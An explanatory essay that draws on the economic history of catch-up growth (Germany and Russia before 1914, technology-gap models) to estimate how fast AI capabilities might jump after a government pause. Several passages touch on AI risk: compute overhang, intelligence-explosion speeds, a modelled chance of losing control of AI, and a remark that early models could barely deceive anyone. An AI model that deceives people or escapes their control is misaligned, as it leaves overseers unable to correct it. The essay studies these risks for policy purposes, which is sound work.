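# Latecomer catch-up as evidence on how fast a technology advances after a pause

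## Why catch-up growth is compared with the end of a pause

Catch-up growth is the fast growth of a country or firm that starts far behind the best technology and adopts what others already know. West Germany and Japan grew this way after the Second World War, and China did after 1978. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the idea famous in the 1950s by arguing that backwardness can be an advantage. More recently, people who work on AI policy have begun to worry that AI could advance in a similar burst after a pause, though for a different reason. If governments halted AI development for some years and then allowed it again, developers would have a store of unused chips and untried ideas, and they might make years of progress in months.

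This worry matters to a current debate about whether to slow or pause AI research. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP) reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of those companies, called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposed speed limits instead. Lifland (2026) responded for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, arguing that it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. People who expect a violent jump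 at the end of a pause have a reason to doubt Lifland's plan that people who expect AI to pick up where it left off do not.

### Two factories

Suppose two factories weave the same cloth, and the best loom on the market gets 2 percent more productive every year. One factory replaces its looms every ten years, and each replacement raises its output per worker by about 22 percent. The other has run the same looms for forty years. When it buys the new model, its output per worker rises by about 120 percent, because it gets forty years of other people's improvements at once.

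The newest loom is the *frontier*, the best technology or productivity level anyone has reached at a given time. The *technology gap* is the distance between what someone uses and the best that is known, which for the old factory is forty years of loom-making. The factory's *backlog* is the known techniques or available inputs it has not yet used. *Catch-up growth* is growth faster than the frontier's, made possible by adopting what others already know.

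Suppose the old factory spreads its purchases over ten years. Loom makers keep improving their product in the meantime, so the factory covers fifty years of progress in ten. That is five times the normal speed, or growth of a little over 10 percent a year instead of 2. In the eleventh year its growth drops back to 2 percent because it has caught up.

The reasoning comes from the economist Moses Abramovitz, whose *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986) separates the age of a machine from the age of the technology in it. A leader buys the best equipment available, so the two ages match. A follower's equipment may be ten years old but use methods that were already thirty years out of date when it arrived, which makes it "obsolete even for its age". Replacing it therefore allows a larger leap than replacing a leader's equipment of the same age. The leaps shrink as the follower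 gets closer to the leader, so Abramovitz expected catch-up to be self-limiting. A follower's backlog of unadopted methods can also be organisational. After 1945, much of Europe's backlog consisted of ways of organising factories and shops that American firms already used and European firms did not.

Abramovitz tested the idea on productivity estimates for 16 industrialised countries from 1870 to 1979. The rank correlation between a country's starting level and its later growth was −0.97, where −1 would mean that the countries' ranking by growth was the exact reverse of their ranking by starting level. The pattern was much less consistent over shorter periods. The correlation was −0.92 for 1950 to 1979, but +0.48 for 1938 to 1950, when war did more damage to the laggards than to the leader, and only −0.13 for the last six years. All 16 countries had industrialised by the time anyone compiled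 the figures, so the sample leaves out those that stayed poor. In Abramovitz's account, a gap creates a potential for fast growth, but a country realises it only with enough *social capability*, meaning the skills and institutions it needs to exploit advanced technology.

Output per worker can also rise when a factory gives each weaver more looms of the old kind. Economists separate better methods from accumulation with *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. Suppose output grows by 8 percent in a year, capital by 10 percent and labour by 2 percent, and capital has a weight of one third in production. The extra inputs explain about 4.7 points of the growth, and the remaining 3.3 points are growth in total factor productivity. The National Research Council's *Strategies for U.S. Economic Growth* (1988) recounts early exercises of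 this kind in which extra inputs left 85 percent of the growth in output per head unexplained. Abramovitz called that residual "a measure of our ignorance", which is a caution against reading it as pure technology.

AI progress has the same two sources. Developers can use more computing power (compute) or find algorithms that get more out of the compute they have. Most versions of the overhang worry start with compute.

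### A five-year ban on AI progress

A *pause* is a deliberate, temporary halt or cap on the development of a technology. In the standard scenario for AI, described in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), governments ban all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years, while chip makers keep improving their products. When the ban ends completely, developers can immediately train systems with far more compute than anyone could have used before, and capabilities rise rapidly until they return to the trajectory they would have followed without a ban.

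The *overhang* is the gap between the capability reached under a restriction and the capability developers could quickly reach without it. *Overhang release* is the burst of progress people expect when the restriction ends and developers close that gap.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) suggests measuring the overhang in factors of ten of training compute. The compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses that rate in an economic model of an AI company under regulation. Ten doublings in five years would multiply compute by about 1,000. This is an upper figure, because part of the historical growth came from bigger budgets rather than better chips, and companies under a ban would have less reason to keep buying. Research speed would also rise less than compute. If it grows with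 the square root of compute, as in Gan's illustration, a company that resumes after one year has four times the compute and at first moves twice as fast as it would have done. The same calculation gives a factor of 32 after five years.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) examines an AI Futures Project proposal under which the United States and China would pause software progress around 2030 but let compute keep growing. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. Companies could also keep researching algorithms during the pause, but they would have to publish them, and an international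 body would forbid the dangerous ones. Anyone who broke the deal could then use the forbidden algorithms almost at once. All of these speeds are estimates, because nobody has yet observed an intelligence explosion.

Progress may not return to its old path after a pause, even if developers have a bigger stock of chips. *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extreme cases. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and companies jump back onto it as soon as they are allowed to. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, and everything arrives five years late. The post places the truth between the two, partly because developers learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one. It adds that rapid progress requires the restriction to end suddenly, since raising the limit step by step would spread the catch-up over a longer period. Whether other technologies have ever caught up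 this way after a halt is disputed.

A jump in capability after a pause would matter for safety because researchers would have five years with the models that existed when the ban began, and then perhaps weeks with each stronger generation. They would have less chance to study each generation before the next arrived, and the public, companies and governments would have less time to adapt. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that time is most valuable close to dangerous levels of capability, when researchers have better models to work with and a clearer view of what they face. Amodei similarly argues, about the 2023 calls for a pause, that the models of that period could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so using them to study the dangers of later ones would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

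Faster progress after a pause does not always add danger, though. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a given model in the world, which builds up month by month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model, which depends on the size of the step. A company that hurries after a pause spends fewer months at each level, so less of the first danger builds up. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start of an 18-month run-up to AI that outperforms top experts cuts the probability of losing control from 75 percent to about 70 percent. The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, and the result assumes that a hurried step is no more dangerous than the same step taken slowly. The overhang worry depends on hurried steps being more dangerous, in which case faster catch-up could add risk.

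### Where the comparison fits

Catch-up growth and the end of a pause are broadly similar, with one large difference. A latecomer copies a leader who kept advancing, but after a universal pause nobody is ahead to copy.

| | A latecomer | AI developers after a universal pause |
|---|---|---|
| Who is behind? | One country or firm | Every developer |
| Behind what? | Methods that leaders already use | A level that current chips and ideas might allow, but that nobody has reached |
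| What fills the backlog? | Machines, designs and ways of organising work from elsewhere | Chips made during the pause, and algorithms that nobody has tried at full scale |
| What releases it? | Investment, trade, reform or access to a leader's know-how | The end of the ban |

Under a strict reading of the definitions, every paused developer is at the frontier on the day the ban ends. A burst of progress would then be the frontier itself moving unusually fast, which Abramovitz's argument does not predict. The owner of the old factory knows that the new loom works because he can watch one running next door. After a universal pause, developers would have to find out for themselves which of their saved-up ideas work, and at what size.

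With chips, however, AI developers could be better placed than any latecomer. A factory needs years to buy and install its looms. The first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) is a temporary pause in which companies spend all their compute on running existing models for customers. When the pause ended, the chips would already be installed and working, and companies could switch them to training. The proposal concedes that companies might stockpile training data in advance and that engineers would keep making models cheaper to run, both of which would add to the backlog.

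The comparison also depends on who pauses. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. If the pause lasted longer than that and the rival kept going, the former leader would resume behind the rival and could copy it, like any other latecomer. A universal pause could instead leave many actors just below the threshold and ready to race when it lifts, which is what the philosopher Toby Ord warns a moratorium might do, as summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

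### Four measurements

An economy, a chip maker and an AI company have little in common, but four measurements put their histories on one scale.

1. The gap at the start, in years behind the frontier or as a ratio of levels. The old factory began forty years behind.
2. The peak speed, as a multiple of the frontier's normal speed. Growth of 10 percent a year is spectacular for a national economy and would be a near standstill for AI training compute, so only the multiple allows a comparison.
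3. The time the follower took to close the gap, or to get as far as it ever got.
4. The point where the process stopped: at the frontier, short of it or beyond it.

If a gap of *g* years closes in *T* years while the frontier keeps its normal pace, the follower's average speed is 1 + *g*/*T* times normal, and its peak speed is at least that. For the factory, which closes a 40-year gap in 10 years, the average is 1 + 40/10, or 5 times normal. After a universal ban on AI, the frontier itself has not moved, so the gap has to be measured against the old trend. Returning to that trend within one year of the end of a five-year ban would take an average of six times the normal speed, and returning within five years would take twice the normal speed. If progress resumed at its old rate, the gap would never close.

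The usual picture of overhang release assumes that AI climbs back to its old trend line and then slows down. Abramovitz's account of countries leaves open where catch-up stops. A follower may stall early because its schools, banks or firms cannot handle the newer methods, or it may improve those methods so much along the way that it overtakes the leader.

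## Gerschenkron on Germany and Russia before 1914

In the mid-twentieth century, many scholars thought that poor countries would industrialise by going through the same stages as England. Marx had written that a less advanced country could see its own future in a more advanced one. Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, called this a half-truth in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). Germany did follow England's road in the later nineteenth century, but it could borrow from England, which had had nobody to borrow from. Gerschenkron argued that late starters therefore industrialise faster than the pioneer did, and in a different way.

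### Tension and spurt

In Gerschenkron's account, a backward country has a *tension* between what it produces and what it could produce with methods already used abroad. Every improvement abroad adds to the tension. Obstacles at home, such as serfdom or a lack of capital, can hold the country back for a long time. Eventually the potential gain becomes large enough that a government or a group of bankers finds a way around the obstacles.

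Growth then comes in a burst because industries depend on each other. A railway is of little use until it joins two towns. An ironworks needs coal and a railway to carry it, and the mine and the railway need the ironworks as a customer. A small start fails, so a country either does nothing or builds many industries at once. Gerschenkron called this burst the "great spurt", meaning a sudden rise in the growth of manufacturing and mining that continues through an international recession. This definition rules out a good harvest or an ordinary boom. But Barsby (1969) pointed out in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development* that brief international recessions came every few years. Almost any long expansion therefore meets the second condition.

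The 1962 book has six propositions, which Lin (2016), in *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages*, reproduces in full. The more backward a country was when it began to industrialise:

1. the more likely it was to begin with a sudden spurt of fast manufacturing growth;
2. the more it favoured large plants and large firms;
3. the more it concentrated on producer goods, such as steel and machinery, over consumer goods, such as cloth;
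4. the harder it squeezed its people's consumption;
5. the more it relied on special institutions to supply capital and guide firms, and the more coercive those institutions were;
6. the less its farmers helped by becoming richer and buying industrial goods.

Borrowed technology explains several of these. By the late nineteenth century the best available steelworks were large, so a country that bought the latest design also got large plants and heavy industry. Gerschenkron argued that modern machines were attractive even where wages were low, because peasants were plentiful but disciplined factory workers were scarce.

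### Banks in Germany, the state in Russia

Gerschenkron thought that a country could find substitutes for whatever prerequisites of industrialisation it lacked, such as a stock of private savings or a class of entrepreneurs. A common view in the 1950s was that industrialisation could not begin without them.

English factory owners had little need of investment banks or state finance, because their early mills were small enough to pay for out of profits and local credit. When Germany industrialised, plants cost far more, savings were scarce and scattered, and experienced entrepreneurs were hard to find. Large investment banks gathered the savings, lent them to heavy industry for long periods and helped run the firms. In Russia, capital was too scarce and distrust of industry too widespread for banks to do this. The state did it instead, most vigorously under Sergei Witte, finance minister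 from 1892 to 1903. It built railways, which created demand for rails, coal and engines, and taxed the peasants to pay for them.

Gerschenkron expected each substitute to become unnecessary in time. According to Motosuke Udaka, who reviewed the 1962 book, Gerschenkron thought that Russian banks took over the state's role after the 1905 revolution, that the pressure on the peasants eased, and that Russian industry was becoming more like Germany's. Firms would next have become able to finance themselves.

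### Veblen on the borrower's advantage

In *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915), the American economist Thorstein Veblen had already given another reason why a borrower might do well. People who develop a technique surround it with customs that limit how they use it. These customs don't spread easily, especially across a language border, so the borrower gets the technique without most of them, as something close to a bare principle that it can use fully, improve and apply to new things. Veblen's example is prehistoric farmers near the Baltic who seem to have acquired cattle from nomadic herders and put them to other uses.

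Leading countries also have old equipment whose parts have to work together. Veblen pointed to British railways, which kept using small goods wagons because their tracks, sidings and terminals suited them. No company could gain much by buying larger wagons alone. A country building its first railways could choose the larger size from the start.

Economists often speak of a "Veblen-Gerschenkron hypothesis" that a larger gap produces faster catch-up. Cypher (2012), in *Veblen y el origen de la hipótesis del catching-up*, found no evidence that Veblen held this view, and Gerschenkron's book refers to Veblen only once. Veblen was explaining Germany alone, and gave as much weight to the state and the obedience of its subjects as to machines. Cypher adds that Germany did not get the technology through investment by foreign companies. By about 1912 Germany was itself one of the four largest foreign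 investors in the world.

Veblen argued that a borrower of technology may overtake the leader if it is free of the leader's old equipment and habits. No developer would have this advantage after a universal pause in AI, since each would restart with its own.

### How fast the two countries grew

Gerschenkron estimated that Russian industrial output grew by about 8 percent a year in the 1890s. Growth then fell to about 1.5 percent a year between 1900 and 1906, and recovered to a little over 6 percent between 1907 and 1913. British industry grew by less than 2 percent a year in the 1890s, less than a quarter of the Russian rate.

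Growth rates do not show how much of the gap closed. Paul Bairoch (1982), in *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980*, estimated manufacturing output per head on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100:

| | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 64 | 87 | 100 | 115 |
| Germany | 15 | 25 | 52 | 85 |
| Russia | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

Germany's industrial output per head rose from less than a quarter of the British level to about three quarters in 53 years. Its total industrial output grew by about 5 percent a year from 1880 to 1913, roughly three times as fast as Britain's, and by 1913 it was larger than Britain's. But the United States had overtaken Britain in output per head by then. Bairoch put the United States at 126 per head, so Germany in 1913 was at about two thirds of the highest level any country had reached.

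Russia's result is much less impressive. Its industry produced an eighth as much per head as Britain's in 1860, a ninth in 1880, and a little over a sixth in 1913. Russian income per head was about 30 percent of Britain's in both 1870 and 1913, according to Angus Maddison's historical estimates, which Lin also uses. Most Russians were still farmers, so even a spurt of rapid industrial growth could not raise average income much.

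The comparison changes when catch-up is measured in years of British progress. Germany was at roughly the British level of 1800 in 1860 and roughly the British level of 1880 in 1913. It covered 80 years of British progress in 53 years, one and a half times Britain's historical pace. Between 1880 and 1913, Russia went from about the British level of 1750 to that of 1815, which is twice Britain's pace. Russia's figure is higher than Germany's only because Britain had advanced slowly in the eighteenth century.

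### Revisions to the figures

The 8 percent figure depends on the industries and years covered. Bairoch's totals for Russia imply growth of about 3.4 percent a year from 1880 to 1900. They cover an extra decade and include village crafts, which grew more slowly than the factories in Gerschenkron's index.

Measured growth also depends on which year's prices are used. Gerschenkron discovered this in a 1951 study of Soviet machinery, described in Fishlow's (2003) review essay. New kinds of machine are expensive at first, then get cheaper as factories make more of them. Valuing output at the early prices gives the most weight to the fastest-growing products, so total growth looks faster than it does at later prices. Soviet planners used prices from 1926–27, which made their growth rates much too high even though no one falsified the figures. Economists now call this the Gerschenkron effect. It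 is a reason for caution about any spurt in new industries, including the spurts in Gerschenkron's own theory.

Later work has also questioned whether Russian consumers were squeezed to pay for industry. Paul Gregory (1982), in *Russian National Income, 1885–1913*, estimated that the whole economy grew a little over 3 percent a year, and Gregory's work on grain suggests that peasants were keeping more of it per head. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that the state funded industry by impoverishing the countryside.

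Italy is the clearest case of a growth spurt that looked smaller after later research. Gerschenkron calculated that Italian industry grew by 6.7 percent a year between 1896 and 1908, after years of near stagnation. Stefano Fenoaltea's *Notes on the Rate of Industrial Growth in Italy, 1861–1913* (2003) rebuilt the index and found long upswings and downswings around a steadier trend. The boom after 1896 was real, but it looked more like the upper half of a cycle than a break with the past.

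### Tests across Europe

Barsby made what he believed was the first quantitative test of the thesis. He ranked six countries (France, Germany, Denmark, Sweden, Italy and Russia) by backwardness and compared the ranking with three features of their spurts: the growth of manufacturing, the emphasis on producer goods and the growth of farm productivity. He left out England because a pioneer has nobody to borrow from. One measure of backwardness combined income per head with the share of workers in agriculture, relative to England. The other was the date of the spurt, with a later date counting as more backward. The two measures gave nearly the same ranking.

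Barsby found a rank correlation of 0.94 between a late start and the share of producer goods in manufacturing when the spurt began. This fits the third proposition, but the later countries already had their heavy industries before they began to grow fast, which fits poorly with Gerschenkron's account. Barsby concluded that they had absorbed foreign technology gradually rather than all at once.

With only six countries, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to pass the usual 5 percent test, so only a nearly perfect ordering counts as evidence. The date of the spurt is also a poor measure of how far behind Britain a country was. A country that started in 1896 could use electricity and cheap steel, which a country that started in 1829 could not. If the later country grew faster, the reason could be better technology rather than a larger gap.

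Good (1973), in *Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization*, tested the claim about banks. If Gerschenkron was right, banks should have mattered little in England, a lot in moderately backward countries such as Germany, and little again in very backward ones such as Russia, where the state led. Good measured the size of the banks by their assets as a share of gross national product (GNP):

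| | Start of spurt | Bank assets / GNP at start | After 20 years | Growth of the ratio per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1783 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 2.4% |
| France | 1829 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 2.0% |
| Belgium | 1833 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 4.8% |
| Germany | 1850 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 6.3% |
| Denmark | 1870 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 1.1% |
| Sweden | 1880 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.0% |
| Russia | 1884 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 1.3% |
| Italy | 1896 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 2.5% |

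The banks' growth rates mostly fit the theory, except in France, but their sizes contradict it. German banks grew fastest, but they started from almost nothing, and after twenty years they were still about half as large, relative to the economy, as English banks had been at the same stage. Good's explanation is that banking spread across Europe during the century whether or not industry was growing. Late starters such as Sweden and Russia already had banks when their spurts began, while German industry took off before German banking had developed, so the banks had to catch up. The economic historian John Munro similarly argues in his lecture notes that investment banks mattered for very large projects but did not finance all of German industrialisation, and that Gerschenkron's influence has led people to exaggerate their importance.

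Good also suggested a defense of Gerschenkron's argument. German banks may have mattered because of the advice and direction they gave to firms, regardless of the size of their balance sheets. This defense is reasonable and consistent with the growth rates, but testing it would require finding out who actually made the decisions in hundreds of firms.

The best support for Gerschenkron comes from a larger study of how late starters differed, rather than how fast they grew. Prados de la Escosura (2007), in *European Patterns of Development in Historical Perspective*, used data on 18 European countries between 1850 and 1990 to estimate how investment, schooling, trade and the weight of farming normally change as a country gets richer. He then checked whether late starters departed from that norm, and the results tend to confirm that they did. Gerschenkron's claim that late industrialisation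 does not repeat England's therefore looks sounder than his claim about its speed.

### The quarrel over "backwardness"

Gerschenkron never gave a precise definition of backwardness. He had doubts about income per head as a measure, and Barsby had to choose his own measure, admitting that Gerschenkron might have got quite different results. This makes the thesis too easy to defend, because if a poor country grows slowly, one can always say that it was not backward in the relevant way.

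Udaka objected that Gerschenkron paid too little attention to relations between countries. Before 1914 Russia increasingly depended on British and French money, and it bought much of its machinery from Germany. A latecomer can use its backlog only if others will sell it the machines and lend it the money to buy them. Fishlow, who is much more sympathetic to Gerschenkron, thinks he neglected the classes and interests that fight for control of the state. The state that substituted for missing banks was not neutral, and another group in charge might have spent the money on something else.

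Gerschenkron thought Russia was on its way to becoming a western industrial economy until an outside shock, the First World War, ruined it. Udaka preferred the historian Theodore Von Laue's view that Russia was trying to be a great power with an economy too weak to support one, and that this made revolution inevitable. On Von Laue's view, the strain of catching up was part of what ended Russia's catch-up.

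Fishlow defends the theory for making testable predictions that depend on a country's starting point, which he says sets Gerschenkron apart from his contemporaries. This defence is fair, since most of the criticism above came about because Gerschenkron's propositions were definite enough for Barsby and Good to test.

### Whether a gap makes a spurt likely

The claim that a large gap makes a spurt possible is easily confused with the claim that it makes one likely.

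Germany and Russia are good evidence that a spurt is possible. Industry in both countries grew several times as fast as in Britain, using machines and methods that others had already developed. Even half the Russian rate, 4 percent a year, is more than twice the British rate.

The evidence that a spurt is likely is much weaker. Russia was far behind Britain for generations before its industry took off, and it fell further behind between 1860 and 1880. British firms had been free to export their machinery since 1843, but Barsby dates the start of Russia's spurt to 1884. If the gap alone had been enough to cause a spurt, Russia's should have started much earlier.

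The cross-country tests include only countries that did start industrializing. That is sensible for comparing spurts, but it means the tests cannot show how often a backward country has one. Good left out Austria because the idea of a spurt did not fit its history, and Barsby kept France although he doubted that it had had one. Fishlow notes that Gerschenkron did treat Austria as a failure, but that failures were not central to his theory. Lin points out that most poor countries fell further behind in the twentieth century.

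Gerschenkron's first proposition is more careful than many later versions of it, because it covers only how industrialisation begins if it does begin. Tension is supposed to explain why it begins at all, but nobody has measured how much tension is needed or how long a country can endure it.

After an AI pause, developers would not have to wait decades for someone like Witte, because lifting the ban would remove the main obstacle on a known date, and they would already have engineers, capital and customers. Russia's long delay is therefore weak evidence against a burst of progress after a pause. The catch-up of Germany and Russia is also weak evidence for such a burst, since both could copy a more advanced country.

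## How technology-gap models predict a jump

Gerschenkron did not calculate how fast a backward country would grow once something released the tension that had built up. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) provides a model that makes this calculation possible, and much of the later work on technology gaps builds on it. Only two quantities in the model change over time, so it is easy to hold one fixed for a few years and work out what happens when it starts changing again.

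### Practice follows knowledge

Nelson and Phelps wanted to explain what education does for growth. In American agriculture, farmers with more schooling adopted new products and methods earlier, because they could read the technical literature and judge which ideas would be profitable. Farmers with less schooling sensibly waited until their better-educated friends had succeeded with them. Education therefore shortens the time between an invention and its use, as well as making people better at fixed tasks.

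The model has two levels of technology. *A* is technology in practice, meaning the methods that firms actually use. *T* is the level they would use if every new method spread instantly. *T* grows at a constant rate λ, for reasons outside the model, and *A* follows it:

dA/dt = φ(T − A)

The number φ is the speed at which firms close the gap, and it is higher when managers are better educated. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology in practice:

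growth of A = φ(T/A − 1)

If φ is 0.05, *A* grows by 2 percent a year when *T* is 40 percent above *A*, and by 4 percent a year when *T* is 80 percent above *A*.

The gap tends towards a steady size. When *A* grows faster than *T*, the gap shrinks and *A* slows down. When *A* grows more slowly, the gap widens and *A* speeds up. The two end up growing at the same rate, λ. Setting φ(T/A − 1) equal to λ gives a steady gap of

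(T − A)/A = λ/φ

With λ = 0.02 and φ = 0.05, *T* stays 40 percent above *A*, so practice lags knowledge by about 17 years. Better education narrows this gap but does not change the long-run growth rate.

An actor who starts off the steady path returns to it gradually. Write A* for the steady path, which equals φ/(φ + λ) times *T*. Both *A* and A* obey the same equation, so the distance between them shrinks at the rate φ:

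A(t) = A*(t) + [A(0) − A*(0)]e^(−φt)

The steady path grows at λ, so the distance as a percentage of the path shrinks at the rate φ + λ.

### Stopping practice for ten years

The calculation here extends Nelson and Phelps's model to include a pause, which the original did not. Its parameters are illustrative, not estimated from data.

Suppose that *A* is on its steady path when a government forbids firms to adopt anything new for *P* years. *A* stays where it is, while *T* grows at some rate λ′, which may be lower than λ. When the ban ends, the ratio T/A has risen from 1 + λ/φ to (1 + λ/φ)e^(λ′P), and *T* goes back to growing at λ. Putting the new ratio into the growth equation gives

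growth at release = (φ + λ)e^(λ′P) − φ

For a ten-year pause with λ = 0.02 and φ = 0.05, the results are:

| Growth of *T* during the pause | Growth of *A* at release | Multiple of normal speed | Permanent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year (λ′ = λ) | 3.6% a year | 1.8 | None |
| 1% a year | 2.7% a year | 1.4 | 5 years |
| 0 | 2% a year | 1 | 10 years |

The same model can therefore produce either a full rebound or a plain delay, the two extremes that AI Impacts described. People who disagree about which is closer to the truth may differ only on how much knowledge would build up during the pause, not on how catch-up works.

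The answer depends partly on what *T* stands for. Nelson and Phelps defined it as the stock of knowledge available to innovators, which researchers can add to even if no firm is allowed to use the results. Studies that compare countries usually use the leading country's productivity instead. Under this second definition, *T* stops growing if the leader pauses too, and nothing is left to cause a rebound. An AI pause could fall anywhere between these cases, depending on what it forbids.

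A ban on research alone would have the opposite effect from a ban on adoption. If *T* stops for ten years but firms can still adopt what is already known, *A* rises from 71 percent of *T* to 83 percent as firms use up part of their backlog. When research resumes, *A* grows by only about 1 percent a year at first, half its normal speed.

Even the full rebound in the table is slow. At release, *A* is 18 percent below the path it would have followed without a pause. This shortfall shrinks by about 7 percent a year, so it takes about ten years to halve. By then growth has dropped back to 2.7 percent, and practice is still almost five years behind that path. A burst that makes years of progress in months needs a much larger φ. With φ = 0.5, growth at release would be 13.5 percent a year, and the shortfall would halve in 16 months.

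For whole countries, 0.05 does not look too low. In *The modeling of technology diffusion*, Cichy (2008) fitted a modified version of the model to 28 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) between 1981 and 1999. The average coefficient was between 0.01 and 0.02, so a country with half the technology level of the United States gained one to two percentage points a year on it if both spent the same share of income on research. A φ of 0.015 in the pause formula gives growth of 2.8 percent at release, and the shortfall takes twenty years to halve. The comparison is rough because Cichy's equation counts a country's own research separately.

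Nelson and Phelps also had a simpler model, in which firms adopt every technique a fixed number of years after its invention. In that model, technology in use would return to its old path as soon as a pause ended, because firms would immediately adopt every technique whose delay had passed. Nelson and Phelps were not satisfied with this model because they thought the delay should depend on how profitable the unused techniques are.

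### A speed limit on catching up

In the equation dA/dt = φ(T − A), a large enough gap between T and A can make a country grow at any speed. This is hard to believe when the gap is between a village workshop and a modern chip factory.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared this linear form with a logistic one. Leaving out a term they include for a country's own innovation, the logistic form is

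growth of A = φ(1 − A/T)

The growth of *A* cannot exceed φ, however far *A* falls behind. Benhabib and Spiegel suggest that very distant technologies are harder to adopt, perhaps because they suit countries with more capital and skills.

For a slow-moving technology, the two forms give similar results. A logistic φ of 0.07 produces the same steady gap as before, and growth after the ten-year pause is 2.9 percent instead of 3.6 percent.

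The difference is much larger for a fast technology. Suppose, again for illustration, that *T* grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, or about 65 percent every year, including during a three-year pause. With φ = 1 in the linear form and φ = 1.5 in the logistic form, *A* starts at two thirds of *T* in both. During the pause, *T* goes from 1.5 times *A* to 6.7 times *A*. Right after the pause, *A* grows at a rate of about 5.7 a year in the linear form, which would double it in about six weeks, and about 1.3 a year in the logistic form, which would double it in about six and a half months. In normal times *A* doubles every 17 months.

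Neither rate lasts, because the gap starts to close at once. The table shows how many years *A* is behind the path it would have followed without a pause:

| Time since release | Linear form | Logistic form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 year | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 years | Less than 0.1 | 0.3 |

Developers make about 3.6 years of normal progress in the first year under the linear form, and about 2.4 years under the logistic form. Both forms produce a burst that ends on the old path, but people would have much more time to react under the logistic form.

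In the logistic form, an actor can also fall further behind forever. This happens if φ is smaller than λ, because *A* then grows more slowly than *T* at any distance. In Benhabib and Spiegel's full version, it happens when a follower's φ and its own rate of innovation add up to less than the leader's rate of innovation. In the linear form, every follower eventually grows as fast as the leader, though it may remain far behind.

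Catch-up fails in the logistic form because φ is low, not because the gap is wide. A pause widens the gap but need not reduce φ. If φ exceeds λ both before and after the pause, *A* returns to its steady distance from *T*, no matter how long the pause lasted.

### Evidence for the two forms

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the linear and logistic forms on the productivity growth of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. Their equation has an extra parameter, *s*, which they estimated from the data. The equation takes the linear form when *s* is −1 and the logistic form when *s* is 1. The main estimates were 2.3 and 3.2, and variants with other controls and measures of schooling gave values between 0.8 and 1.3. These estimates are imprecise, but all are more than two standard errors above −1. The data are therefore stronger evidence against the linear form than for the exact logistic one.

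Their model also implies a minimum level of education for catching up, which they put at an average of 1.78 years of schooling among adults in 1960. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 had slower productivity growth than the United States over the next 35 years. The exceptions were India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Syria and Botswana.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because slow growth was common everywhere. About half of the countries above the education threshold fell behind too. The 2002 draft contrasts the result with the whole sample, reporting that 49 countries grew faster than the United States, but its own country-by-country table shows only 32 that did and 51 that grew more slowly.

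Other studies also found that large gaps often failed to close. Kremer, Willis and You (2023) recount that tests in the 1990s found little sign that poor countries had been catching up since the 1960s. *Catching up and falling behind* (Stokey, 2014) compares incomes in 127 countries with American income in 1960 and 2008. Few countries had narrowed the gap, and nearly all of those were in Europe or East Asia. If every country had the same φ, the linear form would predict much more catching up than this.

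However, poor countries may have a lower φ, in which case the linear form predicts that they stay far behind while growing at the leader's rate. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) build their main model on that view in *Technology and Economic Development*. In this model, institutions, education and credit determine each country's place relative to the frontier, and a country grows unusually fast only while it is below that place. They note that the world distribution of income has been largely stable since the 1950s, and they treat thresholds below which countries fall behind as an optional extension.

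Comparisons between countries may never settle the choice between the linear and logistic forms, because a poor country differs from a rich one in much more than its distance from the frontier. Adults in Nepal, for example, had on average less than a month of schooling in 1960, whereas engineers who stop work for three years keep their education. A better test for a pause would compare similar developers who stopped for different lengths of time. If their speed at restart kept rising with the gap, that would favour the linear form, and if it levelled off, the logistic one.

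### What φ leaves out

φ puts everything that affects the speed of adoption into one number. Abramovitz separated a country's potential for catching up, which depends on the technology gap and on social capability, from the pace at which it realises that potential. The pace in any given decade depends on other things, such as whether trade and foreign investment bring in knowledge, how easily workers can move to new industries, and whether there is enough demand to make investment worthwhile. A country can have a large backlog and skilled people and still grow slowly because nobody is investing. This helps to explain why catch-up in Abramovitz's figures is so regular over a century and so uneven from one decade to the next.

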